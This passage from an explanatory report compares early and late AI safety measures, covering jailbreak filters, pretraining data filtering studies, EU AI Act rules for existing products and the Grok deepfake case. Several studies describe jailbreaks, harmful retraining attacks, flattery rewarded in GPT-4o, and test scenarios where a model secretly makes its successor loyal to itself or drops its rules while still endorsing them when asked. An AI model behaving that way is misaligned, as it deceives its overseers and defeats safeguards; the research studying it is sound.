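Later research suggests that updates can be quick but must continue for as long as the product does. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a filter on one month of data and found that its accuracy fell over the next nine months as successful jailbreaks changed. The change was slow enough that the filter could learn from its own labels on new data, which reduces the need for people to label examples. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, but as many as 38 for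 some attacks. Its best performance was often lower against the more complex attacks.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small filter in regular use through six rounds of updates. In each round, AI agents write pairs of harmful and harmless examples based on a recent failure, pick out those that are hard for the current filter, and retrain the filter on them. A filter installed before launch would need the same upkeep.

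Anthropic had to make an urgent update in June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around its filters against hacking, and the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

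The suspension lasted 19 days, but the company was also reviewing the evidence with the government during that time, so retraining the classifier may have taken much less time. Anthropic considered the weakness minor because several less capable models could do the same things, yet every user lost access. How much a late fix disrupts a product can depend more on how others react to the failure than on the engineering work.

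### Who bears the cost of false alarms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew was too broad. The filter sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After launch, staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. The August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%.

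Placing a filter around the finished model protected Anthropic from the first day and let most customers use the model sooner, but people with harmless biology questions got worse answers for about two months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users also complained of sessions stopping in the middle of a task. Professional biologists gained little when Anthropic loosened the filter, because it still covered subjects such as virology and drug design.

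Some customers also pay for false alarms directly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the company charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers. It charges for them to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. If a weaker model then answers, the customer pays for that too, minus a credit for part of the added cost.

Anthropic later made its hacking filters less intrusive as well. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of its coding product, Claude Code. Some of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, so a lower rate of interventions doesn't always mean that a classifier has become more accurate.

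Because a filter is separate from the model, a company can also relax it for particular customers. Anthropic offers vetted organizations the same model under another name, Mythos 5.1, with looser filters for security work and the life sciences. If it had instead removed the relevant material from the training data, it would have needed a different model for those customers.

### Harms and conversations that a filter misses

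A filter covers only the categories its developers have named. Anthropic did not train its chemical-weapons classifiers to recognize other dangers, such as plans for a bank robbery. Some harms are also hard to define as a category. A classifier can recognize instructions for making a nerve agent in a single answer, but flattery or emotional dependence may become harmful only over weeks of conversations that each look innocent. A filter would therefore have been a poor substitute for the retraining that OpenAI did after GPT-4o.

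A filter also protects only the conversations that pass through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the biological-weapons filters there, along with the records that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through these platforms.

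Anthropic later used another model to check every message people had sent during that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. The review found little sign of misuse, but the gap shows that controls outside the model can be switched off by mistake. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't gain that knowledge through a wrong setting.

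### When an added filter is enough

A filter added late is a cheap and adequate substitute for earlier work when the harm is easy to recognize in a conversation, few customers do legitimate work close to it, and the company can fix a failure before it does much damage. For example, a shop whose customer service chatbot has started giving out recipes for fireworks could add a filter with little loss to its customers. In this case, *k* from the earlier worked example would be close to 1. Waiting might also help the company set the thresholds, because it would have real conversations to test them on.

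Biological weapons are different because the potential harm, *H*, is so large. A filter may still be the best control available, but a company can't safely wait for an incident before adding one. The filter should be running at launch, even if it refuses too many harmless requests at first.

Filters don't help if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. A filter works because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can check what goes in and out. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, and the developer can't recall the copies. Someone can also copy a filtered model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, then release the new model without any safeguards. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has to build whatever protection it can into the model before release.

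## Training experiments that compare early and late safety measures

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model behaves better if it learns people's preferences throughout pretraining or only near the end. The researchers trained very small models, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), to avoid toxic language, personal data such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the usual style rules.

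The best of their five methods left the bad text in the training data but labeled it. Software scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learned from both kinds of text, and the researchers then started its output with the "good" label. The average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be toxic, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

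The same method was also tested later in training, on models that had ordinary pretraining on the first 50% or 90% of the data and labels only on the rest. The personal data score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 when all the data was labeled, 0.0018 when the last half was labeled and 0.0023 when the last tenth was labeled. The fully labeled models also resisted prompts meant to extract personal data better. They did about as badly after ten rounds of increasingly refined attacks as a late-labeled model did after one.

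The early models also saw two to ten times as many labels as the late ones, so timing was not the only difference between them. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback matters a great deal. However, even the last tenth of training was a larger share than developers used in two projects they cite, where corrections after pretraining made up less than 2% of training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

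The strongest evidence for acting early concerns knowledge that a developer doesn't want a model to have. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on subjects such as altering viruses. They tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 relevant scientific papers, and software searched every training document for them. More than 90% of the documents went straight into the training data because they contained fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classified as being about the dangerous subjects. Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computing needed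 for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The strict filter reduced the model's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions from 43% to 35% (guessing would give 25%). When the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, its score fell from 36% to 24%, about chance. Its average score on general tests fell by only half a percentage point.

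The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material while leaving the rest alone. The two methods worked about equally well at first. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though nobody was trying to defeat it. The filtered models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subjects from the same training.

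They also attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one adjustment of the model's weights), more than ten times as many as the post-training methods did. Earlier methods for making models resist tampering had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), so anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless datasets and tests they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make. Material about real weapons would be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

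A filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering therefore protects much less if an assistant can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could often find the material without the assistant.

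A company that runs the model on its own servers could benefit from this weakness by giving all users the same model but connecting it to a restricted database only for vetted biologists. It would then have less need to train a separate model for trusted customers.

The experiment compares the best protection available before a model exists with some of the best available afterward, rather than one method at two different times.

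### Teaching a model to handle harmful requests

Removing bad text is less useful when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored the training data for 1.7-billion-parameter models from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then tried several ways of dealing with the harmful part. After subsequent safety training, all the models refused most harmful requests.

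The differences appeared after the researchers trained the models a little further on school math problems, as a company might do to adapt a model to a particular job. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this extra training. Each row from the third onward adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
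| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of less harmful text, with its risks explained | 33.6% |
| Conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons based on harmful text | 20.0% |
| Warning tags in harmful text, with a search method that uses them | 8.4% |

Training only on safe text made the model worse than training on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if it has never seen any.

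The last improvement depends partly on a control that runs while the model is answering, so a developer shouldn't expect to get from 38.8% to 8.4% by changing the training data alone. The software considers several possible continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to a warning tag, which takes more computing for each answer.

The researchers also tested a model that had ordinary pretraining and was given the tags only in post-training. After the math training, about 30% of harmful requests to this model succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. Some of this gap may come from the rewritten text and moral lessons, which this model was not trained on.

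*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to comment regularly on whether a text is safe. Models that learned this in both pretraining and post-training recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for models that learned it only in post-training, but raised slightly more false alarms. Further training quickly erased the behavior in models that had learned it only in post-training. Here too, the models that started early received more of the safety training.

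### Whether the earliest start is best

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding safety material earlier in pretraining is always better. It used the same kinds of material and the same size of model as *Safety Pretraining*, which several of the same researchers had worked on. They introduced the material to one model at the start of a 600-billion-token run, to a second after 20% of the run, and to a third after 60%. The second and third models saw only safe text until then, and a fourth saw only safe text throughout.

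With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on math, the 20% start gave the best results. With the search method based on warning tags, starting at the beginning was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the tags go with. The 20% and 60% starts still did better against jailbreaks optimized by computer for each model.

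Adding safety material early did not make the models less capable. The model trained with it from the beginning averaged 37.2% on general tests, compared with 35.6% for the model that started 60% of the way through training. The early model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

Models that started on safety material earlier saw more of it in total, yet a later start sometimes worked better, so the amount of material can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts first, but they did not test this. Some of the smaller differences could also be chance, because training the same model twice can produce somewhat different results.

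Even the 60% start is earlier than a company fixing a released product would usually begin. It leaves 240 billion tokens of pretraining, far more than post-training normally uses. The study can help a developer plan a new model, but it provides little evidence about retrofitting a released one.

### Late training that came close

Adding safety material after pretraining has finished is a better test of retrofitting. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. They hypothesized that models form expectations about how an AI acts from the text about AI in their training data, much of which describes AI going wrong.

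The researchers tested models of 6.9 billion parameters on 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one misaligned action, which goes against what the developers intended. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. On the main set of questions, a model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time before post-training. Adding the documents throughout pretraining reduced this to 9%.

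The researchers also took a model that had completed ordinary pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After the same post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout. The late model had trained on only about a tenth as many of the new documents. It also lost less general ability, averaging 47% on tests, compared with 45% for the early model and 49% for an ordinary model.

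A company could do this after release if it had kept a copy of the model from before post-training. The extra billion tokens come to less than 0.2% of the original run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The company would also have to repeat post-training, and the main part of that used about 4 billion tokens here. Together, the two steps come to roughly 1% of the original training. Including the documents from the start would also have added about 1%, so *k*, the ratio of late to early cost in the earlier worked example, is close to 1 for this safety measure.

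This is only one result, and a test with two possible answers is a crude measure of how a model would behave in use. The researchers also based their documents on situations in the main set of questions. They partly addressed this by testing the models on a separate set of questions that had no matching documents. On that set, adding the documents throughout pretraining reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so the 2-point gap between early and late could be due to chance, and either could be better.

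Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, also began with models that had finished pretraining. Before post-training, they added a stage in which the model learned from both harmful and ordinary requests. For each request, the model itself wrote out the purpose, the relevant facts and the likely consequences of answering, and a second model checked the results. The stage used about 200 million tokens.

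One experiment used the same reasoning examples to train two versions of a model with 4 billion parameters. With ordinary fine-tuning, a short round of training on example answers, 22.8% of attacks succeeded, no better than with standard examples. With the new stage, which works more like pretraining, 7.5% succeeded. Both versions learned from the examples after pretraining, so the improvement came from the training method and not from an earlier start.

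The protection also lasted fairly well through later training. After post-training with equal numbers of safety and general examples, 5.5% of attacks succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model. With general examples only, the rate was 7.6%. When the researchers instead trained the same original model on the data from Maini and colleagues, the rate rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. They added that data to a finished model, so the comparison doesn't show that the new stage is better than safety pretraining from scratch. Their post-training examples also used their own method's reasoning format, which may have helped preserve its effect.

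### Why early measures can last longer

Post-training usually makes small changes to a model that has already learned a great deal. Research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often affects mainly the first few words of an answer. A model that would have begun with harmful instructions begins with a refusal instead, but it can still produce the instructions if its answer gets past those first words. Further training can accidentally undo this small change, even if the new examples are all about math.

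If a model never learned the instructions, an attacker has to teach them rather than recover them. This explains why filtering works well for detailed scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, because a model can pick these up from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtered models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

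The effects of early training on a model's behavior can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional trading company whose dispatchers choose ships either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the principles conflicted.

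After learning about the charter from 190 million tokens of documents, the largest model followed it in 90% of these cases. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked, so a company that only questioned its model about the rules would have missed the change.

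The later training in this experiment contradicted the earlier training, whereas the math problems in *Safety Pretraining* had nothing to do with safety. The effects of early training seem to survive unrelated training much better than even a little training in the opposite direction. A company can introduce such a conflict by accident, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-4o for answers that users liked, which made it more flattering. Better values from pretraining might not have prevented that.

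The early documents did help with rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. A developer therefore can't rely on a written list of principles to cover every situation its examples leave out.

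### The price of repeating pretraining

Removing knowledge is the one case here in which a late change could cost a hundred times as much as an early one. Suppose a pretraining run costs $100 million and filtering adds 0.83%, as it did in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering before the run costs $830,000. Filtering after release means paying for the filter and a second run, which costs $100.83 million, about 121 times as much. Ignoring any harm from waiting, filtering early would be worth it if the chance of needing the filter later were above about 0.8%.

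The ratio is so high mainly because the early cost is so low, and it falls quickly if the early cost includes more than computing. If experts and engineers spent another $5 million designing the filter, the early cost would be $5.83 million and the late cost $105.83 million, a ratio of 18. Filtering also makes the model less useful, since a crude filter removes harmless biology as well. In *Deep Ignorance*, using the classifier more widely reduced this loss, but the filtered models then retained slightly more of the unwanted knowledge.

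A company would rarely repeat a training run just to filter the data. It could instead put a classifier around its current model and filter the data for the next one, which it was going to train anyway. The computing for the filter would then cost about as much as if the company had planned it from the start, but customers would use a less protected model in the meantime. This option is much worse for a developer that has published its weights, because it can't recall the old model.

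One run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the computing contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. Researchers can afford to repeat such experiments with small models, but the cost makes outsiders unlikely to repeat them with the largest commercial ones.

### From small models to commercial ones

Almost all of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tice and colleagues describe theirs as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial models, and trained them on about a quarter as much text as Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Results can change with size. Baines and colleagues found that no amount of their documents affected the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model, but the documents did affect models with 12 billion or more. However, models at every larger size they tested remained sensitive to a few conflicting examples.

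Early training may matter more in large models. Tice and colleagues cite research in which the influence of pretraining grew with the size of the model and the amount of data. But commercial developers also do far more post-training than these researchers did, including long periods of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward as the model tries tasks. More of this training could weaken the effects of early training, or it could make the effects of late training last longer. The experiments so far have mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues used only general tasks in reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model ended up just 1.4 points less safe than when they included safety tasks and rewards. The difference was 13.2 points for a model without the extra stage. Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents had much less influence on the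 model's choices when they replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

The findings about filtering may transfer to larger models better than those about behavior, because a larger model still has to get detailed facts from somewhere. But a larger model may also infer more of the removed material from the harmless science that remains, and no experiment here tested that. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

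How much durability matters also depends on who can retrain the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can retrain the model only as far as the company allows, so resistance to 10,000 steps of hostile training matters mainly for published weights. But companies often retrain their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The models in *Safety Pretraining* looked similarly safe until they were trained further, so a company's own updates could remove protection that seemed sound at launch.

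## European rules for AI products already on sale

Developers can usually decide whether changing an old product is worth the money, but when a new legal requirement begins, lawmakers have to decide how much of that work to demand. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the Act's deadlines and added a ban. Four of the Act's rules now each treat existing products differently.

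| Rule | Products already on the market | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | By December 2, 2026, if released before August 2, 2026 | From release |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | By August 2, 2027, if released before August 2, 2025 | From release |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Exempt until the design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
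| Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | From December 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 |

### Marks on AI-generated content

The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them as synthetic. A provider can usually add these marks without retraining the model. For example, it can attach hidden data to an image file or have its software favor certain words in a pattern that a detector can find.

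Lawmakers gave providers of existing systems four more months to comply with the marking duty so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". Providers already had two years' notice, since the Act entered into force in August 2024 and the duty was due to begin in August 2026. The EU published the extension on July 24, nine days before the original deadline. The extension therefore mainly helped companies that weren't ready, and it doesn't show that adding marks takes four months.

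Ball (2026) says in a personal newsletter, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer qualified for the extension. The regulation doesn't require these systems to stay unchanged to keep the extension, although it does set that condition for high-risk systems.

Little is known about what providers did by December 2. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had explained how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that such marks make AI writing worse. If they are right, adding the marks has very little downside for users. But a published plan doesn't prove that the marks work, and there appears to be no public count of how many providers met the deadline. Those that missed it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is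 higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

Meeting the deadline may not help the public much either. Ball objects that only machines can read the marks, so someone who receives a marked image in a group chat can't tell from the mark that AI made it. OpenAI's Sora app had both hidden data and a visible watermark when it launched, almost a year before the marking rule began.

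### Older general-purpose models

General-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must keep technical records, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties are mostly paperwork, not safety controls. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

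Developers of newer models have had these duties since August 2025, and developers of older models have two more years to comply. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties until August 2026, so developers of older models get only one extra year before they can be fined.

Lawmakers wrote the 2027 deadline into the Act, but the exemption from retraining comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Under these, developers of older models don't have to retrain them, or make them unlearn material, in any of three situations:

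- It isn't possible to do this for actions the developer performed in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data is unavailable.
- Retrieving that information would place a disproportionate burden on the developer.

The developer must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version is more explicit about what developers of older models must do.

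The exemption is sensible if the alternative is a second pretraining run, which can cost more than a hundred times as much as filtering the data before the first run. But it also favors developers who kept poor records, because missing information counts as a reason not to retrain. The guidelines don't give a figure for a disproportionate burden, so developers have to decide for themselves what qualifies and defend that decision later.

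The exemption seems aimed at copyright and undocumented data rather than dangerous abilities, because the two documents in which developers must explain their use of it cover those subjects. It probably doesn't excuse the developer of a risky older model from controlling it in some other way, such as adding a filter. The guidelines are not legally binding. They describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

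A model can also remain "older" while its developer keeps changing it. Orrick explains that under the guidelines, a model that its original developer trains further is still the same model, even after release. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and updated repeatedly, would therefore have kept its 2027 deadline. A different company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases, generally if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

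Companies that replace their models often may never have to make an old one comply, because they can retire it before the deadline and build what the law requires into the next model. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost a year and a half before the rules for older models take full effect.

### High-risk systems that never change

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose job applicants. These requirements include risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly.

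Under the regulation, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a product before the starting date can keep selling copies of it without new certification for as long as the design stays the same. A significant change ends the exemption, and the provider must then meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including a formal assessment.

The European Parliament and Council say the exemption is meant to give providers enough time and to clarify which rules apply to older systems. A need for time would justify a later deadline, but the exemption has no end date for systems sold to private customers. Lawmakers set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A better argument for the exemption is that companies designed these systems lawfully under the old rules, and without it some would have to redesign them completely or withdraw them from customers who rely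 on them.

This creates a loophole. If a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants in November 2027, a month before the requirements begin, and never changes its design, it could still be selling that program in 2035 without meeting them. A competitor that launches an identical program in January 2028 would have to comply from its first sale. The 2026 amendments widened the loophole by moving the starting date for such programs from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave companies another 16 months to release systems that qualify for the exemption.

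The exemption could also discourage retrofits. If the company later wants to have a person review each rejection, it has to consider whether this is a significant change. If it is, making this modest safety improvement would mean meeting every other requirement too. Leaving the program alone would be cheaper, though worse for applicants.

The exemption's effect on language models depends on how often companies change them. The rule suits machines built to a fixed design better than online software that its provider keeps updating. A hiring tool that switches to a new language model every few months may lose its exemption quickly, while one that its maker has stopped improving could keep it for years. The exemption therefore benefits the least maintained systems most. The Act's bans still apply even to exempt systems.

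### What the deadlines say about cost

In the regulation, lawmakers give reasons for the changes but no figures comparing compliance costs for existing and new products. No official estimate of this kind appears to be public, so it would be a mistake to treat these deadlines as official estimates of what each retrofit costs.

A grace period is a political judgment about how much work it is fair to demand, and how soon. Lawmakers also have to consider how much harm a delay would do, whether regulators are ready, and how companies and the public will react. In the earlier worked example, they might choose a short deadline because a late change is cheap (a low *k*) or because waiting is dangerous (a high *H*), so we can't infer the cost of a change from its deadline alone. Developers of general-purpose models got two years for duties that consist largely of paperwork, six times as long as providers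 got for adding marks to their products' output, but the paperwork doesn't necessarily cost six times as much.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements for both new and old systems because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies. They said that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". A company that builds a control before the standard exists may have to guess what regulators will accept, then redo the work if it guesses wrong, so acting early can cost more than waiting. The regulation doesn't estimate this cost.

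### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers allowed much less time before banning systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They set the same start date for every provider, just over four months after publishing the ban.

The ban covers any system whose purpose is to make such material. It covers general image tools only if they meet two conditions. The tool's design must make such images a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and the provider must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the images and correct misuse once people have noticed or reported it.

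The provider can choose when and where to add these safeguards. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting who can use the tool, and detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. That standard will rise as safeguards improve, so even a provider that built in good controls may have to strengthen them later. Regulators must also consider how a provider released its system, which matters for models with public weights.

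### Grok's image tools

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is also built into his social network, X. Grok has been able to generate images since August 2024. By May 2025, people were using it to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or lingerie. In late December, such requests became a trend on X. A user could post someone's photo with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would reply publicly with the altered picture. An analysis of a 24-hour period on January 5 and 6, 2026, found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, or about 160,000 a day.

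*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the pictures showed child sexual abuse. On January 14, Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

xAI added its restrictions in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | On X, Grok's account generates images in its replies only for paying subscribers | Anyone could use X's "Edit image" feature or Grok's separate website and app |
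| January 14 | xAI announces that X users can no longer use Grok to show real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users could still do it, as could people on Grok's website and app |
| By March 19 | Only paying subscribers can generate images on Grok's website and app | Subscribers could still use the image tools |

The first and third restrictions limited who could use the tools, not what the tools would produce. A paywall probably reduces the number of abusive images, because fewer people have access and those who do have given their payment details, but subscribers can still make them. Only the January 14 change restricted the images themselves, and users could still get the same results in other ways. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found such images still on Grok's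 platform. Some may have been old, so this doesn't show how many new ones Grok was making. To measure how well each restriction worked, researchers would need hourly counts like the one from January, taken before and after each change.

xAI had little reason to be surprised. Apps that "undress" people in photos had been available since at least 2023, and the first reports about Grok came seven months before the trend on X. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, although an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month by the end of the year. She argues that its guardrails were missing because the company had removed them or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value".

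### Whether Grok would have broken the ban

The ban began 11 months after the January trend, so regulators can't apply it to those images, but the case helps show how it would work. The images were foreseeable after the reports in May 2025, and users could reproduce them with a few words and a photo. The outcome under the ban would therefore have depended mostly on xAI's safeguards. A restriction that users could avoid by opening another app would be hard to call reliable, and images that remained for months would suggest that xAI was not correcting misuse it knew about.

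However, many of the January pictures would fall outside the ban. For adults, it covers realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating the picture may be. A separate clause on children relies on the EU's existing definition of child sexual abuse material. The restriction xAI announced on January 14 applied to revealing clothing in general, so in this respect it would have gone further than the law now requires if it had worked everywhere.

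The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. Such a fine could make a company less willing to put off adding safety controls, because the company would bear more of the cost of the harm it does to others, but only if it expects regulators to impose the fine.

### What regulators have done so far

The fastest response came from countries that blocked Grok. Indonesia did so on January 10 and restored access on February 1. Malaysia blocked it from January 11 to January 23, when the authorities accepted that X had added safety measures. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the block five days later, after xAI promised to remove specific tools. These blocks probably put pressure on the company, but many other governments were criticizing it at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed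 to the restrictions.

Formal investigations have taken much longer. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one on January 12 after widespread reports of sexualized deepfakes of adults and minors (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February, and French investigators searched X's Paris offices that month. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken the country's privacy law. xAI also faces lawsuits from people shown in the deepfakes, including three teenagers from Tennessee and a British member of parliament.

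The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Vergnolle. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same law, but that was in late 2025, before the January trend, and over matters such as X's blue checkmarks. X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

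Vergnolle suggests that the EU needed to enforce its existing law more than it needed a new ban. That law required X to assess its risks in advance and publish a report each year. None of its three reports mentioned Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its service, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The requirement to assess risks did not lead X to build adequate controls.

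The same weakness could affect enforcement of the new ban. Under the amended Act, when an AI system is part of a very large platform, regulators are to start with the platform's own risk assessments and audits. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of those documents, as X did, regulators will have little information to start from. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate on its own, demand information and inspect a company's premises, but by then people may already be using the product.

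## How far the software findings apply to language models

The argument for shifting left comes from software engineering. It relies on five assumptions: later work builds on early choices, a repaired fault stays repaired, teams can find faults before release, fixes reach users slowly, and old code stays in use for years. Each assumption is only partly true of language models. Some of the differences make early safety work more valuable than in ordinary software, and others make it less so.

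### Which early choices later work depends on

Boehm attributed rising costs to people building on a mistake before anyone notices it. This explanation fits permissions in a language model product well. If an agent starts with full access to a company's files, engineers write tools that need that access and customers set up processes that rely on it. Training data is a more extreme case, because every later stage of training builds on it. The explanation applies less to filters, because little else in the product depends on them.

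Much of a language model product is ordinary software, and the original findings apply directly to that part. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses. One product processed videos with an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a malicious file and possibly reach internal systems. The engineers updated the tool and cut it off from the network without changing the model.

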